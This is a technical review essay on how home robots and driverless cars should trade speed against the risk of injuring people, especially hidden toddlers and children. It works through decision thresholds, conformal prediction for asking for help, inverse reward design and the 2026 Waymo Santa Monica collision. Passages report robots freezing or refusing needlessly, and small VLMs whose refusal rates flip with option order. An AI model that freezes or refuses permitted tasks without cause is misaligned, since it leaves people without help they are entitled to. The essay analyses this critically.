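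Some earlier studies found that people let a robot come closer if it moves more slowly. Oechsner and colleagues did not see this trade-off. When the object was dangerous, their participants wanted the robot to move more slowly and also stay farther away. They caution that their study did not test the trade-off directly, but a designer could reasonably reduce speed and increase distance together for dangerous objects, rather than let the robot come closer because it is moving slowly. Participants also gave the empty gripper slightly more room than the low-danger objects, and several remarked that it "looks a bit like it's going to choke you". The gripper was open, so closing it when empty might help.

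These settings are for comfort and can't serve as safety limits. The preferred speed for a coffee cup, 0.70 m/s, is above the 0.54 m/s that the contact formula gave for a 15 kg arm and an adult's chest. With the brakes assumed earlier, a robot moving at the preferred speed would need a separation of about 0.84 metres, but people chose to have it stop 0.20 metres away. The coffee cup's danger score is also slightly below the plate's score of 36.7, so the raters probably weren't picturing a full mug at 70 °C.

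### Fitting the model to one person

An average preference will be wrong for many individuals. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, add one adjustable number per person to a safety score based on distance and speed:

score = ((distance − stopping distance − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

All distances are in metres, and the score runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The values 0.46 and 3.7 are conventional boundaries of intimate and social space. The exponent ρ varies from person to person. Suppose a robot 1.5 metres away is approaching at 0.75 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². The expression in brackets is then 0.23. The score is 0.66 for someone with a ρ of 0.29 and 0.02 for someone with a ρ of 2.87, so the same approach can seem fairly safe to one person and alarming to another.

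The study put 61 people, with an average age of 20, into a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty were bystanders, and the other 31 played casualties whom the robot approached and then carried away. Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ to each person's answers afterwards and did not use it to steer the robot. The study therefore shows that ρ can describe people, but it did not test whether they feel safer when a robot adapts to them.

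Bystanders rated their safety at 5.5 out of 7 and casualties at 4.2, yet in places the paper says that casualties felt safer. It bases this on the fitted ρ, which averaged 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders. A likely explanation for the mismatch is that the robot had to come right up to the casualties. They tolerated more closeness than the formula expects, which lowers ρ, but they still felt less safe than people the robot only passed.

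Pandey and colleagues conclude that casualties felt less safe with repetition, because the fitted score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 the second time. But the casualties' own ratings of the trial segments rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5. If ρ stayed the same for each person, the fall in the score must have come from how the robot moved. A household robot that relied on such a score could become more cautious while its users were growing more comfortable, so it should keep asking them how they feel.

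### Is people's care the right target?

All of these methods treat people's behaviour or preferences as the standard, which is a questionable standard because people are often careless. A toddler can only pull a hot drink off a counter if somebody has left it within reach. A robot that learned from enough ordinary kitchens would learn that the edge of the counter is a normal place for a mug, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident of that.

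A robot could copy what people approve of when they stop to think, instead of what they do in a hurry. Many parents who agree that a hot drink shouldn't be passed over a child must have done it anyway. Chen and colleagues' raters also preferred the planner's paths to those of a person steering the arm by remote control, although remote control is awkward and people might have done better with their own hands. However, raters who watch a video may approve of too much caution, because they don't have to wait for the robot to finish. Approval is probably still the better guide where the harm is severe, while ordinary behaviour is probably better for handling things like laptops and sponges.

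Demonstrations also contain very few accidents. If a robot watches 1,000 trips with hot tea past a child and sees no scald, the true scald rate could still be as high as 1 in 330, since a run of 1,000 safe trips would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trips. A robot can learn from these demonstrations how much clearance has usually been enough, but not how close people came to an accident or how much room the rare bad case needs.

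Chen and colleagues' prior partly solves this. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about accidents, so ChatGPT can rate water beside electronics as unsafe even though nobody in the seven videos spilled anything. This works for hazards that people write about, but it gives a rating from 1 to 5 rather than a frequency. A designer who needs to know how often toddlers grab mugs has to look in injury records.

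Customs and tastes vary too. Oechsner and colleagues cite earlier work in which comfortable distances from a robot ranged from 30 to 173 centimetres. Their own participants were mostly young, 79% had a degree, and none was under 16. Fitting the settings to each household is a good remedy within certified limits, but the person who adjusts the robot may not be the person at risk. An adult who likes brisk service would also be choosing for a toddler in the home. Designers have no stated preferences from small children to work with, and they should not use an adult's comfort as a substitute.

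Human care is also suited to a human body, so a heavy robot that copied a person's speed exactly would be much less safe than the person. If a person's forearm and hand have an effective mass of 3 kg, then by the contact formula they could strike an adult's chest at 1.06 m/s before reaching the force limit. That is about twice the speed allowed for the 15 kg robot arm. A person also feels a mug begin to slip, and notices a child in the corner of the eye long before the VLMs described earlier would produce an answer.

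The relative part of human care, meaning which objects deserve more care and roughly how much more, carries over better to robots. Designers can then set the scale from the robot's own weight, brakes and reaction time. If the certified limit of 0.54 m/s applied to a sponge, Oechsner and colleagues' ratios would give 0.52 m/s for a coffee cup and 0.49 m/s for a chef's knife. These reductions are sensible for the comfort of an adult who can see the robot coming, but far too small for a full mug of tea near a toddler. For that case, a designer has to work out the reduction from how likely a scald is and how severe it would be.

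## Choose a level when the robot is unsure what is there

When a robot is unsure what is in a room, acting on the likeliest interpretation can be a mistake. If the robot in the kitchen is 99% sure that no toddler is behind the island, acting this way would mean crossing at full speed. But the right speed depends mostly on what could happen in the other 1% of cases, when a toddler is there.

### How small a chance of a toddler should slow the robot

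The numbers in this example are illustrative. Crossing fast, but still within the certified limits, saves 5 seconds. If a toddler is present, the chance of a scald is 1 in 1,000 at the fast speed and 1 in 20,000 at the slow one. A scald counts as much as 10 million seconds of delay, or about 116 days. If p is the chance that a toddler is there, the expected costs in seconds are:

fast: p × 1/1,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000p

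slow: 5 + p × 1/20,000 × 10,000,000 = 5 + 500p

The two expected losses are equal when 9,500p = 5, so the robot should slow down once the chance of a toddler exceeds 1 in 1,900. It should cross fast only if it is at least about 99.95% sure that the floor is empty. If it is only 99% sure, going fast has an expected loss of 100 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for going slowly.

People will disagree about how much weight to give a scald. If the weight is ten times smaller, the threshold rises to about 1 in 190, and 99% confidence that no toddler is there is still not enough to justify going faster. If the weight is ten times larger, the threshold drops to about 1 in 19,000. At a 1% chance of a toddler, anyone who thinks a scald is worse than about six days of delay should want the robot to go slowly, so the disagreement matters only when a toddler is much less likely than that.

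The chance that a toddler is present is harder to estimate. If a VLM's output puts it below 1 in 1,900, a manufacturer would need about 5,700 scenes with that rating, none containing a toddler, to confirm this with 95% confidence. The scenes would also have to resemble the home in question. So in a house where a toddler lives, the slow speed is a sensible default for hot tea. The robot should speed up only when it has better evidence than a single image showing no toddler, such as an adult saying that the child is at nursery.

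### What another look is worth

The robot could also turn its camera to look behind the island. If this takes 2 seconds and never misses a child, the robot can go fast in the 99% of cases where the floor is empty and slowly in the rest. The expected loss is then 2 + 0.01 × 505, or about 7 seconds, which is less than the 10 seconds for going slowly without looking.

If the robot has only two speeds, a look can't save more than the 5 seconds that slowing down adds. When the chance of a toddler is 1%, even a perfect look is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4.95 seconds. A perfect 2-second look is worth taking when the chance of a toddler is between about 1 in 4,750 and 60%. Below that range the robot should go fast without looking, and above it the robot should go slowly without looking.

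A real camera sometimes misses things. Suppose it misses one toddler in ten. If it shows no toddler, the chance that one is there falls from 1% to about 1 in 990, which is still above the threshold of 1 in 1,900. The robot should go slowly whatever the camera shows, so the look wastes 2 seconds. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point about questions, that information has no positive value if it changes neither what an agent believes nor what it does next. To be worth 2 seconds, a look has to miss fewer than about 3% of toddlers. The VLM that Ravichandran and colleagues chose for their robot judged unsafe areas correctly only 85% of the time.

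Looking for a toddler is more useful if the robot has a good way to respond to finding one. If it finds one and crosses slowly, the expected loss is still 505 seconds, nearly all of it from the remaining scald risk. Suppose the robot could instead put the mug at the back of the counter and ask the adult to carry it, for a loss of 60 seconds. Then the expected loss from taking a perfect 2-second look and acting on the result falls to 2.6 seconds, and a perfect look would be worthwhile even if it took up to 9.4 seconds.

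### When to ask a person

The same reasoning applies to asking questions, and *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule. For each question it could ask, the robot works out how well it could act after each possible answer and averages over the answers. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the best question only if the result is positive. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty is highest just after the robot has asked something and then falls steadily to a minimum, which makes the robot less likely to pester people.

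A robot can also find out by acting, because people correct its mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and being corrected. Relying on correction works well when the robot puts a sponge in the wrong drawer, but not when it scalds someone, because nobody can undo the injury.

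In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) consider a simulated arm that has failed to pick something up and must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit and a wrong one 11, because the robot has to undo it and start again. Asking a person carries a penalty of 3 units, and the answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. With these figures, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for asking is 1 unit and falls to 24% if it is 6. From 8 units upwards, the robot should never ask.

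The six open VLMs that Pathak and Krishna tested did not behave like this. A fourfold change in the cost of a question did not affect how often they asked, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving the answer option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. These were small models, and the best current ones may do better. But even with a better model, it would still be sound to follow Pathak and Krishna's advice and base the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence.

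In the same study, the robot could sometimes answer its own question. A classifier that used force measurements was 99% accurate at identifying why a grasp had failed, while none that used images exceeded 55%. A robot carrying tea could similarly check whether the mug is full by measuring the weight at its wrist, without interrupting anyone.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds refusal to the choice. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot's operator states how bad each response would be in each case:

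| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when it is more than 94.7% likely to be clear, refuses below 40%, and asks in between. These thresholds follow from the losses, so nobody has to tune them by hand.

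Derner tested the method on written instructions with three small language models. On household instructions, the agent's average loss was 0.28 with the method, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the unguarded agent and two prompted versions, one of which had the costs stated in its prompt. With the method, the agent executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new kinds of workplace, with the same settings, it did significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly worse.

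A designer should set the loss separately for each kind of harm, because a single loss for everything unsafe will be far too low for some hazards and too high for others. A loss of 20 lets the robot execute an instruction that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. In the tea example, the loss for going fast when a toddler is present is 10,000 seconds, 2,000 times the loss for slowing down.

### Other rules for choosing under risk

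Expected cost is only one way to score a risky choice. A designer could instead cap the probability of harm and have the robot take the quickest option under the cap. The designer could also use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst few per cent of cases, or look only at the worst case. The table applies each rule to the kitchen when there is a 1% chance that a toddler is there. It adds a third option, refusing the errand, and assumes that this loses the household 300 seconds.

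| Rule | Fast | Slow | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 100 s | 10 s | 300 s | Slow |
| Quickest option with a scald chance below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | None | Fast |
| CVaR, worst 5% of cases | 2,000 s | 105 s | 300 s | Slow |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of cases | 100,000 s | 5,005 s | 300 s | Refuse |
| Worst case | 10,000,000 s | 10,000,005 s | 300 s | Refuse |

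The cap lets the robot go fast because it doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be, so the result would be the same whether the mug held lukewarm water or boiling oil. A cap that looks strict can also permit a lot of harm over time. A robot that ran ten errands a day and took the full allowed risk of 1 in 10,000 on each would have about a 30% chance of scalding someone within a year.

A robot following the worst-case rule refuses the errand, and would refuse almost any errand with hot tea. If it couldn't refuse, it would choose the fast speed, because a scald is possible at either speed and the slow crossing takes 5 seconds longer.

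Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose six conditions for a sensible measure of risk. One is that if a plan costs at least as much as another whatever happens, the measure must not rate the first plan as less risky. Another, subadditivity, is that the risk of two things together must be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Measures that meet the first four conditions are called coherent. Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case meet all six.

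Value at risk is the cost that a plan exceeds with at most a chosen probability, and it is closely related to a cap on the probability of harm. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion with the same probabilities. At a level of 30%, value at risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot using it would choose the second plan despite its 20% chance of disaster. Value at risk also fails subadditivity, so a designer could get around a cap by splitting an errand into ten stages that each stay under it, even though the whole errand exceeds it.

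The popular practice of adding the variance to the average cost breaks a more basic condition, that a controller should not score worse than another if it never does worse. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but the second gets the lower (better) score, 3.44 against 3.75, because its costs vary less.

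Because scalds in the kitchen are rare, averaging over the worst 5% of cases with CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the weight on a scald by 20, which lowers the threshold from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 38,000. CVaR can also be seen as a precaution against a bad estimate. Any coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of possible probabilities, and for CVaR at 5% that set includes a scald being 20 times as likely as the robot estimated. CVaR is therefore a reasonable choice where the estimates are poor, as they will be for toddlers. But a designer who has already raised the weight on a scald to allow for poor estimates should not add CVaR for the same reason, because that would correct for them twice.

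A robot that uses CVaR to decide step by step can also make inconsistent decisions. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case in which a plan is unacceptable at the start but acceptable one step later, whatever happens in that step. Such a robot might reject a plan to pick up the tea even though it would accept continuing from every point on the way. Applying the risk measure at each step and combining the results avoids this inconsistency but makes the final number harder to interpret. For a four-metre errand, expected cost with a well-chosen weight is probably the better starting point because people can check it by hand.

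### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

These rules all need probabilities, and a language model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to them. Conformal prediction gets around this by checking the model's confidence against examples with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask. Their method, KnowNo, works like this:

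1. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score.
2. Beforehand, the researchers label the right option in about 400 example scenes and record the score that the model gave it.
3. They choose a cut-off that enough of the right options reach. For a target of 85%, that is 341 of the 400.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

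Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and someone asks for "my mug" when there are three on the counter. If the mugs score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, two are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one. If they score 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first is above it, so the robot fetches that one. The right option will be above the cut-off in at least 85% of new scenes, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, though the robot will ask more often with a worse model.

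In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. It completed the task in only 76%, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not whether the arm can carry it out. Without help, its plans were right 62% of the time. When Ren and colleagues substituted the weaker GPT-3.5 and checked only the plans, the plans still met the target, but the system asked for help more often, in 86% of trials.

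The guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same distribution as the examples, the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and the person answers faithfully. It doesn't cover a toddler missing from the description, for example, and it fails if the person approves without looking. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots and also assumes that the person answers faithfully.

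Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all scenes. If a toddler is present in 1% of them, a robot can meet a 99% target and still be wrong every time a toddler is there. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee also does not cover individual classes, such as a single disease, and that it fails when the images change or when some conditions become more common than they were in the examples. A designer could calibrate on toddler scenes separately. Certifying a miss rate of 3% requires at least 33 of them, and finding that many would take about 3,300 scenes if the designer collects them at random. That is feasible, but 33 scenes would represent only a few homes.

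The guarantee may not hold in unfamiliar scenes. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested ordinary conformal prediction and a version meant to tolerate some change, and both missed a 90% target in nearly all cases. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, also lost its guarantee on unfamiliar tasks, although it still performed reasonably well. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) partly addresses the problem. It limits how much a given amount of change can reduce coverage, and it keeps a running statistic that grows when new data stop resembling the old. A home robot could fall back to its slow speed when this statistic gets too high, but that takes several unusual observations, so the robot may encounter its first toddler before it slows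 down.

Later methods correct some of KnowNo's other weaknesses. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model reason about whether a task is ambiguous, and its robot asks fewer needless questions than KnowNo when the task is clear. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Its system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes them in words, and has a VLM choose among them or answer "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks what the person wants, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements directly. A spoken answer can tell the tea robot which mug to use, but it won't help if the robot can't hold the mug level.

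For VLAs, *INSIGHT* (2025) found that a model trained to recognise patterns of uncertainty over time was a more reliable trigger for help than conformal prediction. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues calibrate the threshold for asking for help on failures of whole tasks instead of single steps. They run the robot many times at each possible threshold and count the failures. They accept a threshold only if so few failures would be unlikely if the true failure rate were the highest the user allows. They then choose the accepted threshold with the fewest requests for help.

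In simulation, Liu and colleagues met their target in 11 of 12 settings, but the targets were modest. On long tasks with one of the three VLAs, the robot asked for help at 66% of its decision points and succeeded 43% of the time, against a target of 40%. The helper was another trained policy, so no person had to answer the questions. The robot also learns from corrections, and each update to its memory requires a new round of calibration runs. A household can't do those runs every week, so the manufacturer would have to.

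### When the designer did not foresee the situation

So far, the robot has known what matters and been unsure only about the room, but its instructions may also leave out something its designer cares about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but who never considers lava. The robot's instructions contain no meaningful penalty for lava, so it may drive straight in.

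Their solution is to treat the reward function that the engineer wrote as evidence of what the engineer wants, rather than as a full definition of it. The robot considers many possible true rewards. It assumes that an engineer is more likely to write a particular reward function if, in the environment where the engineer tested it, it leads to behaviour that scores well on the true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the test environment)

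Here β sets how competent the robot assumes the engineer is. Suppose an engineer tests a tea robot in a kitchen without children and rewards it only for speed and for not spilling. The true value of carrying hot tea over a toddler might be −10, 0 or +10. All three values would have produced the same behaviour in the test kitchen, so the tests give no evidence about which is right. The robot should plan for the worst value, −10, and keep the tea away from the toddler.

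In simulated grid worlds, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had no category for lava and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. With the new method, the problem was that the robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple function of the raw readings. A kitchen robot that has to label everything from a fixed list could have both problems.

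This is a good argument for caution in situations that the designer didn't foresee, but it applies to good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. One version of the planner compares every option with staying where it is, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. That is a problem in a new house, where nearly everything is unfamiliar. It would help to ask the designer about doubtful cases, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds such queries, though a robot in a home would more often have to ask the household.

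### Robots that freeze

A robot that stands still can also cause harm. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner judges every way forward to be unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They found that the problem had little to do with the individual predictions of where people will walk or the uncertainty in those predictions. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot that knew everybody's path exactly could still freeze if it had no model of cooperation.

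People get through crowds because others make room for them. A planner that treats each person's path as fixed finds no gap, even when one would open if the robot moved forward. The proposed solution is to predict how the robot and the people will adjust to each other as they move. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in 488 runs in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. At about one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

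*Frozone* (2020) steers robots away from places where they are likely to freeze, but concludes that it cannot prevent freezing entirely unless people cooperate. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't show whether the method works at densities beyond those seen in development. An adult at the sink will probably lean in to let a robot past, but a toddler may walk towards it. A home robot should therefore expect cooperation only from people it has identified as adults, and it must still keep the certified distance from them.

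People sometimes want a robot to stop. *Look Further* (2026) cites a study in which people rated a robot that stopped for them as the most polite and most trustworthy, and one that passed quickly as the worst. But people who meet a robot once in a corridor aren't waiting for it to finish a task for them, such as delivering tea. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), some robots intruded less on people's space but failed to reach their goal within the 90-second time limit.

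In a home, people can also override a robot that keeps stopping, which can undo the benefit of its caution. At a 1% chance that a toddler is there, the slow crossing has a 1 in 2 million risk of a scald and the fast one has a 1 in 100,000 risk. Suppose a stricter setting halves the slow risk to 1 in 4 million but annoys the adult into switching the robot to fast on some errands. If that happens on more than about 1 errand in 39, the stricter setting causes more scalds than it prevents. A manufacturer should record how often people override each kind of stop and treat a high rate as a safety problem. It could also let an adult who is tired of waiting release the robot for one crossing without turning off its caution around children.

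### Who should set the weight on harm

Weighting a scald at 10 million seconds is a moral judgement about how much risk a toddler should bear to save other people time. If an hour of the household's time is worth $20, that weight equals about $56,000. Many parents would think that far too low for a serious burn, and setting a higher weight would make the robot more careful.

Derner lets the robot's operator set the losses, and in a home the operator could be the manufacturer or the family. The manufacturer knows how often its robot fails, but it also wants the robot to look quick in a shop, and it may not pay for most of the harm. The family knows who lives in the house and how they feel about waiting, but the adult who changes the setting saves the 5 seconds while the toddler is exposed to the risk. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should keep its safety requirements separate from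 its current task, with a record of who may change them. A guest could then ask for tea quickly without lowering the weight the robot gives to a scald.

A regulator is better placed to protect people who have no say. Majumdar and Pavone imagine a "Robot Certification Agency" that requires owners to deposit enough money to cover a robot's risk before they use the robot. If manufacturers had to pay the deposit, a careless robot would cost them more to sell. The agency would still have to put a price on a child's injury, and it would have very little data on how often home robots injure children. Courts also put a price on harm when they award damages, but only after someone has been hurt, and their standards of care for driving near children may not apply to robots in kitchens.

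A regulator should probably set a minimum weight on injuries, higher for children, and manufacturers should publish the weight they use and the evidence for their scald rates. A household could raise the weight on injuries but not lower it below the minimum. It could set the weight on damage to its own laptop as low as it liked, because the person who saves the time would also pay for the repair.

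## Check the choice against how driverless cars are judged near children

Regulators have hardly begun to judge whether home robots are careful enough, but they already have to judge driverless cars. Much of the US evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On any street with parked vehicles, Waymo's software has to choose how fast to pass something that could hide a child, just as the tea robot does at the kitchen island.

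### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, gives the most detailed account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo hit her with its front right corner.

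NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the collision, describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB had video from a school camera and from the car itself, so its description of a queue is probably right. Most other details are consistent, but the speed at impact comes only from Waymo, in its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026).

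| Detail | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | 17 mph | NTSB and Waymo |
| Speed limit at that point | 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone | NTSB |
| Speed at impact | Under 6 mph | Waymo |
| Speed at which an attentive human driver would have hit her | About 14 mph | Waymo's model |
| Injuries | Minor, with no medical transport | NTSB |

According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said that the girl crossed outside the crosswalk, away from the crossing guard, and that first responders examined her and reported no injuries. Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor injuries.

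On 28 January NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. It is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby, and what the car did after the impact. It is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. NHTSA has since asked the company how it maps school zones and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

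Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the inquiry on 9 November without giving an outcome, and the NTSB's preliminary findings do not identify a probable cause.

### How slowly a car must pass a hidden child

A car moving at speed v travels a distance vt while it reacts, where t is the reaction time, and v²/2a while it brakes at a constant rate a. If a child steps out at a distance d ahead, the car stops in time only if these two distances add up to less than d. Solving for the speed gives

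v = √(t²a² + 2ad) − ta

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for driverless cars. It assumes a reaction time of 1 second, from detection until the brakes act, and braking at 6.5 m/s², which is at the low end for ordinary cars. The table adds a quicker reaction time for comparison.

| Distance at which the child appears | Highest safe speed, 1 s reaction | Highest safe speed, 0.5 s reaction |
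|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4 mph | 6 mph |
| 5 m | 9 mph | 12 mph |
| 10 m | 15 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 m | 24 mph | 30 mph |

At 17 mph, a car needs 12 metres to stop with the slower reaction and 8.2 metres with the quicker one.

The distance to any particular gap between parked vehicles shrinks as the car approaches, so this formula alone would bring the car almost to a halt at every gap. But a child also needs time to get from the gap into the car's path. Once the car is close enough to pass before the child can get there, the limit no longer applies. If the child has to cover a sideways distance s at speed u, the car can avoid hitting the child with its front, whenever the child sets off, as long as

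v ≤ 2a(s/u − t)

Suppose the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and the child walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed that Graubohm and colleagues take from ISO 13855. With 1 metre between the car's path and the parked vehicles, the limit is under 4 mph. With 2 metres it is about 22 mph, so moving over helps far more than slowing down a little. But Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run at 10 km/h, twice the speed used in standard tests. At that speed, the limit with 2 metres of room drops to about 6 mph. If the car takes 1 second to react and has only 1 metre of room, no speed is low enough, even for a child who walks.

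Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three parked motorhomes with only 0.325 metres to spare. At a steady 30 km/h, the stretch took 16.8 seconds. With their speed limit, which also accounts for the car's sensor positions, it took 29.1 seconds, and the car slowed below walking pace at each motorhome. With worst-case assumptions, such as icy roads and a child who sprints, it took 76 seconds. They conclude that the slow, jerky driving in their simulation would be unacceptable in traffic and still would not prevent every collision. They propose either changing the streets so that people cannot step out directly beside moving cars, or having the public openly accept that some of these collisions will happen. They don't think developers should make that decision alone.

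### Braking well and slowing down beforehand

Waymo cites the difference between 6 and 14 mph as evidence of its car's safety benefit. If the figures are right, the benefit is real, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the figures cover only how well the car responded after the girl appeared. NHTSA is asking whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

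Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, that amount was 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started braking at the same point from √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped just as it reached the girl. The highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time is slightly higher, because a slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake. The car would therefore have stopped short of her if it had been going 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier.

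The same reasoning applies to the model driver. Waymo does not give the model's starting speed, but the phrase "in this same situation" suggests 17 mph. If both braked at 6.5 m/s², the model driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 because it started braking about a third of a second later than Waymo's car. With the same delay, it would have avoided the collision by passing the queue at 12 mph. A driver with worse reactions than Waymo's car can therefore still be safer near a school by choosing a lower speed.

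Over 50 metres, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds 0.9 seconds, and driving at 12 mph adds 2.7 seconds. The car would have to accept this seemingly small delay at every queue near every school, though most queues hide nobody. The 15 mph figure also relies on hindsight, since it too would have been too fast if the girl had appeared two metres closer. As with the tea robot, how much delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a child is to be there and how much weight is given to an injury.

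Some rules set how much a car must slow down, regardless of how fast it was going. Graubohm and colleagues report that an EU regulation from 2022 requires a driverless car to slow by at least 20 km/h (12.4 mph) before it hits a pedestrian who comes out of a hidden area. A car that slowed from 25 to 12 mph would pass that test, while one that slowed from 17 to 6 mph would fail, even though it would hit a child at half the speed. The regulation also calls for behaviour that minimises risk before a situation becomes critical, but doesn't specify that behaviour.

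### Three definitions of careful enough

Waymo's model driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, describes how the company uses it. Waymo puts its software and the model into the same simulated situations, in which someone else does something surprising, and compares their collisions and serious injuries. The software has to do at least as well as the model within each group of similar situations, but not in every situation.

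The model is demanding in some respects. Kusano and colleagues note that nobody drives like this all the time, because every driver sometimes looks away. The model also uses the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right, rather than being limited to one chosen in advance. Waymo uses a quicker version when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo also counts a collision with a child as serious if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk to drivers responding to somebody else's mistake.

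This testing covers only urgent responses, so a car could pass it and still drive too fast past a school. Kusano and colleagues describe it as one of several methods Waymo uses, and another may cover the choice of speed. But Waymo's public defence of its car in Santa Monica relied on this kind of comparison, which cannot answer NHTSA's question.

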